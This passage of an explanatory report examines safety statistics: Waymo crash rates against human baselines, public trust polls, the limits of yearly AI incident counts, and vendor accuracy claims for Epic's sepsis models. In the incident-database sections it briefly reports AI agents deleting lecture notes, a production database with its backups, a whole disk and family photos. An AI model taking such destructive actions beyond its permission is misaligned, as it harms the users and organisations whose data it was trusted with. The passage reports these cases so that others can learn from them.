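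Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes that a reasonable person would not report from Waymo's data, but did not increase the human figures to account for unreported crashes. Real drivers probably report fewer crashes than a reasonable person would, so this part of the method may understate Waymo's advantage.

The choice of area for the human baseline can matter even more than underreporting. Waymo's baseline for San Francisco is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Adjusting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes would raise it only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because the IIHS baseline includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's gives most weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. Waymo's latest injury rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than the human rate with its own baseline and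 47% lower with the unadjusted IIHS baseline, so the size of its advantage there is very uncertain.

### What the public sees and believes

News reports often give readers less careful figures. In November 2026, Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had been in 536 of California's 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that year, without saying how far they had driven. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that accidents involving Waymo in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but also that crashes per million miles were falling.

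Some readers also dismissed the IIHS study for a bad reason. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* doubted the comparison because people had driven 222 billion miles and Waymo only 50 million. The large human sample doesn't weaken the comparison, because it makes the human crash rate more certain. Almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, and the confidence interval already accounts for it.

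For *Driverless Cars* (2026), YouGov surveyed 1,112 US citizens in May and asked, "Which do you think is currently safer to ride in?" Of those who answered, 65% chose a car driven by an average person, 7% chose a driverless car, 12% saw no difference and 15% were unsure. Asked about meeting the car as a pedestrian at a crosswalk, 61% preferred a human driver and 11% a driverless car.

Other polls measured feelings or views about a hypothetical future. In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?", and 71% answered "not too" or "not at all" comfortable (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). In a Gallup poll from autumn 2025, only 6% said US roads would be safer if every vehicle were fully driverless, according to Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming—for Everyone Else*. Gallup also found that confidence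 in the cars' safety had fallen since 2018.

The Pew result measures discomfort rather than estimates of risk, so it isn't evidence that people are wrong about the risk. A nervous flyer can know that flying is safer than driving. In YouGov's survey, 49% thought the lack of human assistance was a disadvantage of driverless taxis, and someone could dislike that while having an accurate idea of the crash rate. The Gallup question concerns roads with no human drivers at all, and Waymo's record provides little evidence about those.

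YouGov's question comes much closer to measuring a belief about risk. The majority answer would be wrong for a Waymo ride in Phoenix, but the question was about driverless cars in general and didn't specify a place. Other companies don't publish enough data for a comparison. Only 19% of respondents said their city had driverless taxis. Waymo says that none of the cities in its data has much snow, so someone in Minneapolis who would rather have a human driver in January may well be right.

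Even so, YouGov asked about the present, and most driverless taxis now on US roads are Waymo's, so the majority is probably wrong about the driverless taxis Americans are most likely to be offered. Only 15% answered "not sure", though that option was open to anyone who knew nothing about the subject. YouGov didn't ask how much more dangerous people thought the cars were, so the poll can't show how large the error is.

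Naming Waymo in a survey question might not change the answers much. Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025) asked about "a self-driving taxi service such as Waymo", and 56% said they were unlikely to try one. YouGov's later survey asked about driverless cars in general, and 55% said they would not want to ride in one. The surveys asked different questions of different samples, and both measure willingness more than belief, but they give no sign that people make an exception for Waymo.

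Familiarity may affect public trust more than statistics do. InsideEVs reported a survey of more than 3,000 US consumers in which 52% of those living in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Gallup found that people who had ridden in a driverless car were more likely to consider such cars safer. But people who already trust the cars are more likely to ride in them, and Waymo chose which cities to enter, so neither result proves that experience changes people's views. The polls with known dates were also all conducted before the July 2026 IIHS study, which Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called "a key milestone for earning public trust". There is not yet any evidence that the study has increased trust in Waymo.

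### Is trust too low, or is the evidence too thin?

Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that the evidence for Waymo's safety is strong but that the industry has failed to make people feel safe. His main example is the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Traffic lights went dark across a third of the city, and Waymo's cars sent requests for remote confirmation faster than staff could answer them. Videos showed the cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Waymo later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections during the outage, and none had crashed. The stalled cars made the news, although about 115 people a day die on average in US road crashes.

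Slotkin compares those videos to a used bandage on a hospital floor. The bandage won't hurt patients, but they can see it, and they can't judge the surgery. He adds that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after the same mistake, and that most drivers think they are better than average. YouGov's results suggest that drivers' belief in their own skill explains little of the distrust. When the comparison was with "a car driven by you", 72% preferred the human driver, only seven points more than for an average driver.

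One can also argue that the public is right to wait. For *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) interviewed researchers who were unconvinced by Waymo's record, which then covered 127 million miles. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, said he had not seen an unbiased and transparent analysis and thought it unfair to compare Waymo's driving on slow city streets with human driving in general. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly addresses his concerns because it came from outside the company and excluded freeways from the human figures. But it could not match speeds exactly. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

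Zipper's article also raises the problem of empty cars, which have no occupants to injure. According to Koopman, Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without passengers. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty robotaxi, and those crashes were much less likely to hurt anyone. Empty cars therefore make Waymo's injury figures look better than its driving alone would justify. They can't explain the whole advantage, because Waymo also has 82% fewer airbag crashes, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

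Koopman argues that a major software update could make the cars much more dangerous, so companies should restart their mile counts after each one. Restarting would discard most of the evidence each time, and grouping several versions together is normal in car safety research. But a five-year average is weak evidence about software that Waymo has just installed.

The sceptics' strongest argument is about deaths. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Waymo had two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, which was worse than the national average of about one death per 80 million. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because it measures the two rates differently. When seven cars, including a Waymo, crash and one person dies, the national rate counts that death against the miles of all vehicles on the road, while Raifman's rate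 counts it against Waymo's miles alone.

The IIHS data allow a better comparison because they count every vehicle involved in a fatal crash. Human drivers in the four urban areas were in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been in about six fatal crashes over their 271 million miles. They are known to have been in two. That is encouraging, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo says it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths, and Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles.

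Finally, Zipper argues that safer cars could still cause more crashes in total if people travel more. With 20% fewer crashes per mile and 30% more driving, total crashes would rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. However, 20% is far below any recent estimate for Waymo. If its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. The argument is stronger where robotaxis replace trains and buses, which are much safer than cars.

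Slotkin therefore has a strong case about injuries on city streets where Waymo operates, and Zipper has one about deaths and other companies. They nearly agree on one remedy. Slotkin wants the government to make every operator report its crashes per mile, and Zipper's sources complain that the companies control what outsiders can see.

### Dangers that a crash rate leaves out

A robotaxi can endanger people without hitting anything. According to Waymo's page, a crash counts if another vehicle runs into a car that has stopped in the road. But if the stopped car delays an ambulance by three minutes, the crash rate doesn't include the delay, even if the patient dies. Slotkin leaves out this kind of harm when describing the power cut as awkward but safe. California now requires operators to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid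 an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

Waymo began driverless freeway rides in California in November 2025. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that its cars entered closed freeway construction zones six times in Phoenix and seven times around San Francisco in April and May 2026. One passenger said that his car sped up among warning signs and lights, with police in pursuit, and that he thought he was going to die. Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct the software. It returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

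The correction didn't work well enough. On 5 November 2026 three Waymos drove into a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else too, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo said the Route 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries.

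*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) cites Waymo's claims of 95% and 82% fewer crashes and remarks that this record did not stop California from imposing the ban. However, the record does not measure safety on freeways. Waymo excludes them from its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and it did not drive there without a human driver during the IIHS study period.

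The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. If none of the 16 entries into construction zones led to a crash, that would still be compatible with a crash risk of up to about 17% per entry, even if the entries were independent, and the people at risk would be road workers on foot. The DMV also knew that Waymo had already tried and failed to fix the problem, which it could not have learned from a crash rate.

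Waymo also recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed an update to fix the problem. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed.

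Smart Cities Dive reported that Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, responded to the IIHS study by urging people to judge the cars on millions of miles of data and not on "a single viral video". That is good advice for judging the risk of an ordinary crash on a city street. But a video of a car driving through a closed construction zone can still be evidence of a real defect, particularly when the same thing has happened a dozen times before. Koopman expects the public to keep comparing robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, whatever the overall statistics show.

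## Yearly counts of AI incidents

Waymo publishes its mileage, so readers can calculate its crash rate. Nobody publishes comparable usage figures for chatbots, deepfakes, facial recognition or most other uses of AI. The best-known safety figures for AI as a whole are yearly totals of reported incidents, which the press often presents as signs of growing danger.

### How the databases collect cases

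The most quoted totals come from the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020. People submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide whether an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The editors then combine all the articles about one event into a single entry. By October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to Abraham and colleagues.

One entry can cover a single death or harm to thousands of people. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many cases the entries on chatbots and self-harm covered. The two entries for 2024 covered one person each. The twelve for 2025 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because a few described whole groups of users.

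The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection. Its software gathers news in many languages, and an AI model labels each event an incident or a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to harm. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. Entries from two days that month include a £154 million takeover fraud with documents forged with ChatGPT, an airline's plan to outsource 850 jobs (classed as an incident) and a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years (classed as a hazard). *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) left the monitor out of its analysis of 499 incidents because of the monitor's automated selection and broad definition.

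### Totals in the AI Index

Both series reach a wide audience through the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) states that policymakers use the Index to inform their decisions, though this is the publisher's own description.

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) gives 233 incidents for 2024, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) gives 362 for 2025. Newspapers repeat both figures. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (Stanford HAI, 2024) gave 123 for 2023. The table's totals for 2022 and 2023 follow from the growth rates that the Index published.

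| Edition | Latest year | Year before | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123 (2023) | 93 (2022) | 32% |
| 2025 | 233 (2024) | 149 (2023) | 56% |
| 2026 | 362 (2025) | 233 (2024) | 55% |

The total for 2023 rose from 123 to about 149 between two editions because editors keep adding older cases. Footnotes in the last two editions warn of such changes, but the changes also affect the growth rates. The 2025 edition compared a new count for 2024 with a count for 2023 that included another year of additions. The 2026 edition compared its new count with 233, the Index's first published total for 2024. If every comparison used first-published totals, growth would be 89% and then 55%, which would show a marked slowdown instead of a steady rise.

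The totals also depend on where the editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 entries added to the database between February and April 2026, at least eight of which concern events from 2024. Atherton, an editor at the database, had been searching news from the Balkans and elsewhere in south-eastern Europe for cases the database had missed.

Reuel explains that the rise in 2024 probably reflects wider use of AI and greater public awareness, and that many incidents go unreported. Stanford's shorter summaries are more alarming. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* put the same figure under the heading "A Jump in Problematic AI". *The 2026 AI Index Report* listed "incidents rising sharply" among its main findings but gave no figure for the growth in AI use.

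News outlets differ in how fully they explain the rise in reported incidents. In a Kenyan newspaper, Wanyoike's *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024* (2025) said the "dramatic rise" pointed to growing challenges, and that risks were increasing as AI spread into daily life. That is a reasonable claim about total harm, but not about the risk of each use. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* repeated both the database's totals and the OECD's, but linked them to wider deployment. In TIME, Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) quoted Atherton's view that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny.

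No survey seems to have asked readers what they conclude from the yearly totals. Abraham and colleagues expect incident reports to make people think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common. That is plausible, but they did not measure anyone's beliefs.

### The comparison with California's collision records

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where the database can be checked against a more complete record. In April 2026, Abraham and colleagues compared its self-driving incidents with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous cars. One of the researchers, Sean McGregor, had introduced the database in a 2021 paper. The researchers say their comparison covers 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025. Those dates span only 74 months, but the percentages in the paper are consistent with 85.

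The database had at most four incidents in any month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion and 0 would mean no linear relationship. A linear relationship with one series therefore accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Because news can arrive late, the researchers also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The highest correlation, at a delay of two months, was 0.199, which could be due to chance.

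Small numbers explain some of this weak correlation. Suppose California averaged nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists covered a random one in eleven. The database would then be a fair sample of collisions, but the correlation would still be only about 0.47. The actual correlation is far lower, so small numbers can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also tested whether the database could identify the phase of a risk, an idea they took from the monitoring of epidemics. They define six phases:

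- No evidenced occurrence: nobody has yet recorded an incident.
- Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate.
- Rapid expansion: incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls.
- Endemic and unmitigated: incidents settle at a high rate.
- Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
- Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work.

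A rule assigned each month to a phase according to the number of incidents and the recent trend. The researchers applied it once to the database and once to California's records. The results agreed in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. Chance would have produced agreement in 9.7%, given how often each series fell into each phase. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

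kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give, so the two sources barely agreed.

Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. The rule placed all of these months in the first phase, and California's records never fell into that phase. Of the other 39 months, 13 matched, compared with about eight expected by chance. The researchers say that a phase should depend on a rate, but their rule used counts for both series. The low kappa is therefore good evidence that the database is a poor guide to the pattern of collisions, but it doesn't show how well the database tracks danger per mile.

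The two sources also define their cases differently, so the two series would not have matched even with perfect reporting. California's reports cover collisions during autonomous testing in the state, while the database includes near misses, software faults and events elsewhere. Its 75 self-driving incidents since 2014 include an incident involving the navigation app Waze and a wildfire, as well as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver assistance.

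Press coverage can differ widely from what happens on the road, as it did for Cruise, a robotaxi company. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the database's average score for self-driving risk was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because the accident had attracted so much coverage. The increase was small enough to be due to chance, but the score certainly did not fall along with Cruise's collisions.

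Abraham and colleagues found a flat count and a falling rate of incidents from December 2020 to November 2024, when companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. The database recorded 39 incidents in that time, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. Over the four years, that would add up to a fall of about 1.1, which is large compared with the average of 1.67. But the p-value was 0.274, so if the true rate were constant, a trend at least this steep in either direction would appear about 27% of the time.

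The fall is therefore weak evidence that self-driving cars became safer. The calculation also divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. Even a significant fall could have come from journalists losing interest in minor robotaxi mishaps.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

Most kinds of AI have no measure of use comparable to mileage, so the OECD compares incidents with the volume of AI news. It writes on its monitor's page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the same monitor, describes the share as stable while the number of incidents rises. Either description is a useful correction for readers who have seen only the rising totals.

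Dividing incident counts by the volume of AI news adjusts for growing interest in AI. If newspapers hire more AI reporters, stories about harm and other AI stories should both increase, and the share about harm should stay about the same. But news volume is a poor measure of exposure. Suppose incidents in the news rise from 100 to 150 while all AI events in the news rise from 10,000 to 20,000 because of product launches, share prices and disputes over data centres. The share falls from 1% to 0.75%, even if nobody uses AI more than before. Conversely, exposure can grow much faster than news, because another hundred million users may attract little coverage when a chatbot already has hundreds of millions.

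Media attention also shifts between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes' share of coverage grew, some themes' share shrank, and other themes came and went. A theme's share can shrink even as the number of reports on it grows. For example, if the total doubles and a theme's share drops from 20% to 15%, the number of reports on that theme rises by half.

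Even a fall in the number of reports can mislead. Booth found that the AI Incident Database had fewer reports of discrimination by AI in 2025 than in 2024. AI systems may have become fairer, or editors may have shifted their attention to deepfakes and chatbots.

### Harms that never become entries

The totals also leave out most of the harm. In November 2026 the OECD's monitor recorded that Anthropic's Claude had deleted a University of Chicago law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. The monitor would probably not have recorded the same accident on an unknown accountant's laptop.

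Other people never discover that AI has harmed them. Someone denied a loan by an algorithm may assume that a bank employee made the decision. Scam victims may know which social network carried the advertisement but not which program produced the fake video. According to Booth, the AI developer was unknown in more than a third of the database's incidents since 2023, so the database is also unreliable for comparing companies.

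Some harms have no single event for a journalist to report. Li and colleagues took their cases from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, both of which define an incident as a single event. Harm that builds up over months or years, such as a loss of critical thinking, is therefore unlikely to appear in them. A yearly total can overstate how fast the risk of AI is growing and still greatly understate how much harm AI does.

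### How a blog post became a "study"

The database's editors publish regular roundups of new entries. The roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 was the post on deepfake-enabled fraud that the Guardian called a study in its headline. The Irish Examiner's *AI experts say deepfakes now at 'industrial' scale* more accurately attributed the finding to an analysis by AI experts. TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) kept the Guardian's label, calling the post "a study by the AI Incident Database".

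The roundups list cases that editors have found, so they don't measure how common deepfake fraud is. That would require a defined sample and some estimate of all fraud. In Atherton's next roundup, scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media were again the largest group, with 22 of the 109 new entries. Nine of those 22 came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, in the region where Atherton had been searching. An editor who had spent those months reading court filings might have found a different leading category.

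The entries prove that deepfake fraud happens in many countries and follows similar patterns, which is useful for banks and police forces to know. They can't show how common it is or whether a person's chance of losing money to it has increased, though it may well be as widespread as the headlines claimed.

### Proposed repairs

The repair that deals most directly with the main fault is to collect exposure figures. Mengesha and colleagues begin with a narrowly defined question, like theirs about chatbots and self-harm. They then estimate harm and exposure separately and sort the result into four categories:

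| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

A regulator would learn far more from classifying harms this way than from a yearly total. A "concentrating" harm, for example, calls for protecting the shrinking group of people who still face it, even if the number of incidents is falling. But companies hold most of the usage data, which makes harms difficult to classify. Rough estimates for chatbots and self-harm made "mitigating" the most likely category, but far from certain.

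Where no usage data exist, researchers have to use a substitute, which can be a poor one. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars on eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Stars record interest in a program, but a criminal who makes a thousand fake videos with it may never give it a star.

Correcting for reporting delay addresses only the undercount in the latest months of an incident record, which occurs because some reports have not yet arrived. In Abraham and colleagues' data, the average delay was 170 days for self-driving incidents. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day, and 97.7% of incidents appeared within four months. The researchers used these delays to estimate how many recent incidents were missing, multiplying the newest month's deepfake count by as much as five. This should prevent a false fall at the end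 of a chart, but it can't account for incidents that are never reported or for an editor later searching Bulgarian news for scams from two years earlier.

Classifying incidents by severity would help readers distinguish a rise in harmless mistakes from a rise in deaths, if the classification measured the right thing. Abraham and colleagues tried weighting the 75 self-driving incidents by severity, from 1 for negligible to 50 for severe, using ratings of each incident's effect on national security. None was rated "severe", and only three reached the third level, "substantial": the Waze incident, the allegations of misrepresentation against Tesla, and the Cruise accident. The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 both ranked below the allegations against Tesla.

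The researchers recognise this problem and recommend an established scale of crash injuries. Applying a suitable scale to thousands of reports is also becoming easier. Simon Mylius, one of the researchers, built a tool that uses a language model to sort the database's incidents by type and severity, although Booth reported in January 2026 that the team had not fully validated it. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds severity labels to a much larger multilingual news collection and separates reports of actual events from general discussion of risk. Both still depend on what journalists choose to cover.

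Abraham and colleagues would prefer to have panels of experts declare which phase a risk has reached, much as health agencies do in an epidemic. They argue that experts could combine the incident record with knowledge of how companies use a technology. To demonstrate this, they read the database's self-driving reports and identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. The last two matched important changes in California's collision records.

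That is only a modest success. The test was not blind, because the same people made the inferences and analysed California's records. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so their method could detect changes in the amount of driving but not a decline in safety. A convincing test would give the incident reports to experts who had not seen the collision data and compare their answers with that data.

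The labels also leave room for judgement that readers may not notice. Under the six-phase rule, the period since March 2022 counted as endemic and mitigated for deepfakes. The researchers called it endemic and *unmitigated*, because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level. Their reasoning is sensible, but a headline writer would see only "mitigated" or "unmitigated", not the judgement behind the choice. Even so, a declaration from a panel that had to publish its evidence and reasons would be better than a phrase in a blog post, and newspapers evidently want somebody to make such declarations.

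The database's editors collect incidents so that people can learn from them, which is a good answer to many of these criticisms. The title of McGregor's 2021 paper describes the purpose as preventing repeated failures by cataloguing incidents, and Atherton told Booth, "Without tracking failures, we can't fix them." An incomplete collection can serve that purpose well. The 109 entries in the spring 2026 roundup include four reports of AI agents deleting things they should have kept: a company's production database, another organisation's database together with its backup snapshots, a user's entire disk drive and 15 years of family photographs. A company about to give an agent access to its files can learn from these cases to keep backups where the agent can't reach them. It can see the value of that precaution without knowing how common such accidents are, but it would need to know their frequency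 before deciding whether the agent was safe enough to use at all.

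## Accuracy claims for AI sold to hospitals

A hospital that buys AI software usually gets an accuracy score or an error rate with it. The vendor calculates that figure, often from other hospitals' patients, and the buyer has to decide whether it will hold for its own patients.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to 4% higher mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a program that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when a score passes a threshold. Epic developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds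 of US hospitals installed it.

Epic's documentation listed an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Because the AUC covers all possible alert thresholds, a hospital can't tell from it how many cases the model will miss at the threshold the hospital chooses, or how many alerts staff will have to answer.

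*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the results at the threshold Michigan used, which was within Epic's recommended range.

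| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of stays with sepsis that triggered an alert | 33% |
| Specificity | Share of stays without sepsis that triggered no alert | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of stays with an alert that involved sepsis | 12% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of stays without an alert that were free of sepsis | 95% |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays, or about 6,900. Only 843 of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one case. The 95% in the last row is only slightly higher than the share of all stays that were free of sepsis, which was about 93%. The model caught sepsis that clinicians had missed in only 7% of the patients who had it.

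A University of Michigan researcher said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. His team identified it using criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so a score that rises afterwards can look like a good prediction while giving the doctor no new information.

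Michigan's result was not typical of every hospital either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external validations of the first model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Buyers who expected Epic's figures to hold at their own hospital could therefore have been right or badly wrong. Nobody seems to have surveyed buyers about what they expected, but a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, says the model was less effective than Michigan's doctors had originally thought.

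### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the first version's statistical method with a large set of decision trees. It defines sepsis by clinical criteria, as signs of a suspected infection together with failing organs. Hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version at three sites.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four US health systems that had each tuned it first. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

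| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate in the sample | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the results supported the developer's claim. Three of the four AUCs matched or exceeded Epic's range, and Michigan's fell just short. The new version also performed better than the old one on every measure at every site. Among the cases it detected, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, depending on the site.

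Despite the model's good AUC, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. If staff need to know who is about to develop sepsis, they would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make any single alert more reliable.

The last row of the table affects the sensitivity figure. Epic advises against relying on the model during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis by the end of that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases. Leaving these patients out is reasonable in a study of prediction, but a hospital manager who reads "60%"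 could easily think it covers every case.

The AUC itself depends on what the researchers count, so a vendor could truthfully advertise different AUCs for the same model on the same patients. When the researchers counted each visit or stay once, the AUC was 0.92 at MetroHealth and 0.82 at Michigan. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and when they treated every score as a separate prediction of sepsis during the stay, the AUCs were 0.83 and 0.72.

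The study may make the model look better than it is. It counts a case as sepsis only if a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture (a test for infection in a body fluid), and an alert could prompt those orders. Sepsis rates stayed the same after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The study also didn't examine whether fewer patients died, although the alerts are meant to prevent deaths.

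Publishing a bad result did not quickly change what hospitals used. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the original. All four health systems in the 2026 study, including Michigan, had relied on the old model for alerts until they installed the new one, and Michigan's data on the new one begin in November 2024. Some hospitals had grounds for keeping the old model, because its AUC reached 0.84 at one of the four sites, but a hospital could only know how well the model worked there by testing it locally.

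### One accuracy figure in two hospitals

Suppose a vendor's program correctly classifies 90% of patients with sepsis and 90% of patients without it. The vendor can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy to any hospital. Two hospitals each use the program on 10,000 patients, and sepsis is more common at one of them. The sepsis rates below are close to the lowest and highest rates in the four health systems, 2.2% and 7.1%, before the researchers excluded any patients.

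| | Community hospital | Specialist hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 (2%) | 700 (7%) |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 630 |
| False alarms | 980 | 930 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 84% | 60% |

The general formula for the share of alerts that are correct is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

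Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. For the community hospital, the formula gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. When a disease is rare, a small error rate among the many healthy patients can produce more alerts than the disease does. Nurses at the community hospital would see about five false alarms for every real case and might start ignoring the program. Nurses at the specialist hospital would see three false alarms for every two real cases. Most alerts at both hospitals would therefore be false, even though the program is described as "90% accurate".

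Hospitals differ in more than prevalence. MetroHealth had less than half of Michigan's sepsis rate, yet a larger share of its alerts were correct, because the model's specificity there was 96%, compared with 83% at Michigan. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on patients who arrive with an infection than on those who develop sepsis in hospital, and that specialist centres have more complicated patients. A buyer therefore can't reliably predict the share of correct alerts from the vendor's sensitivity and specificity and the local prevalence.

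### Pieces Technologies and the "severe hallucination rate"

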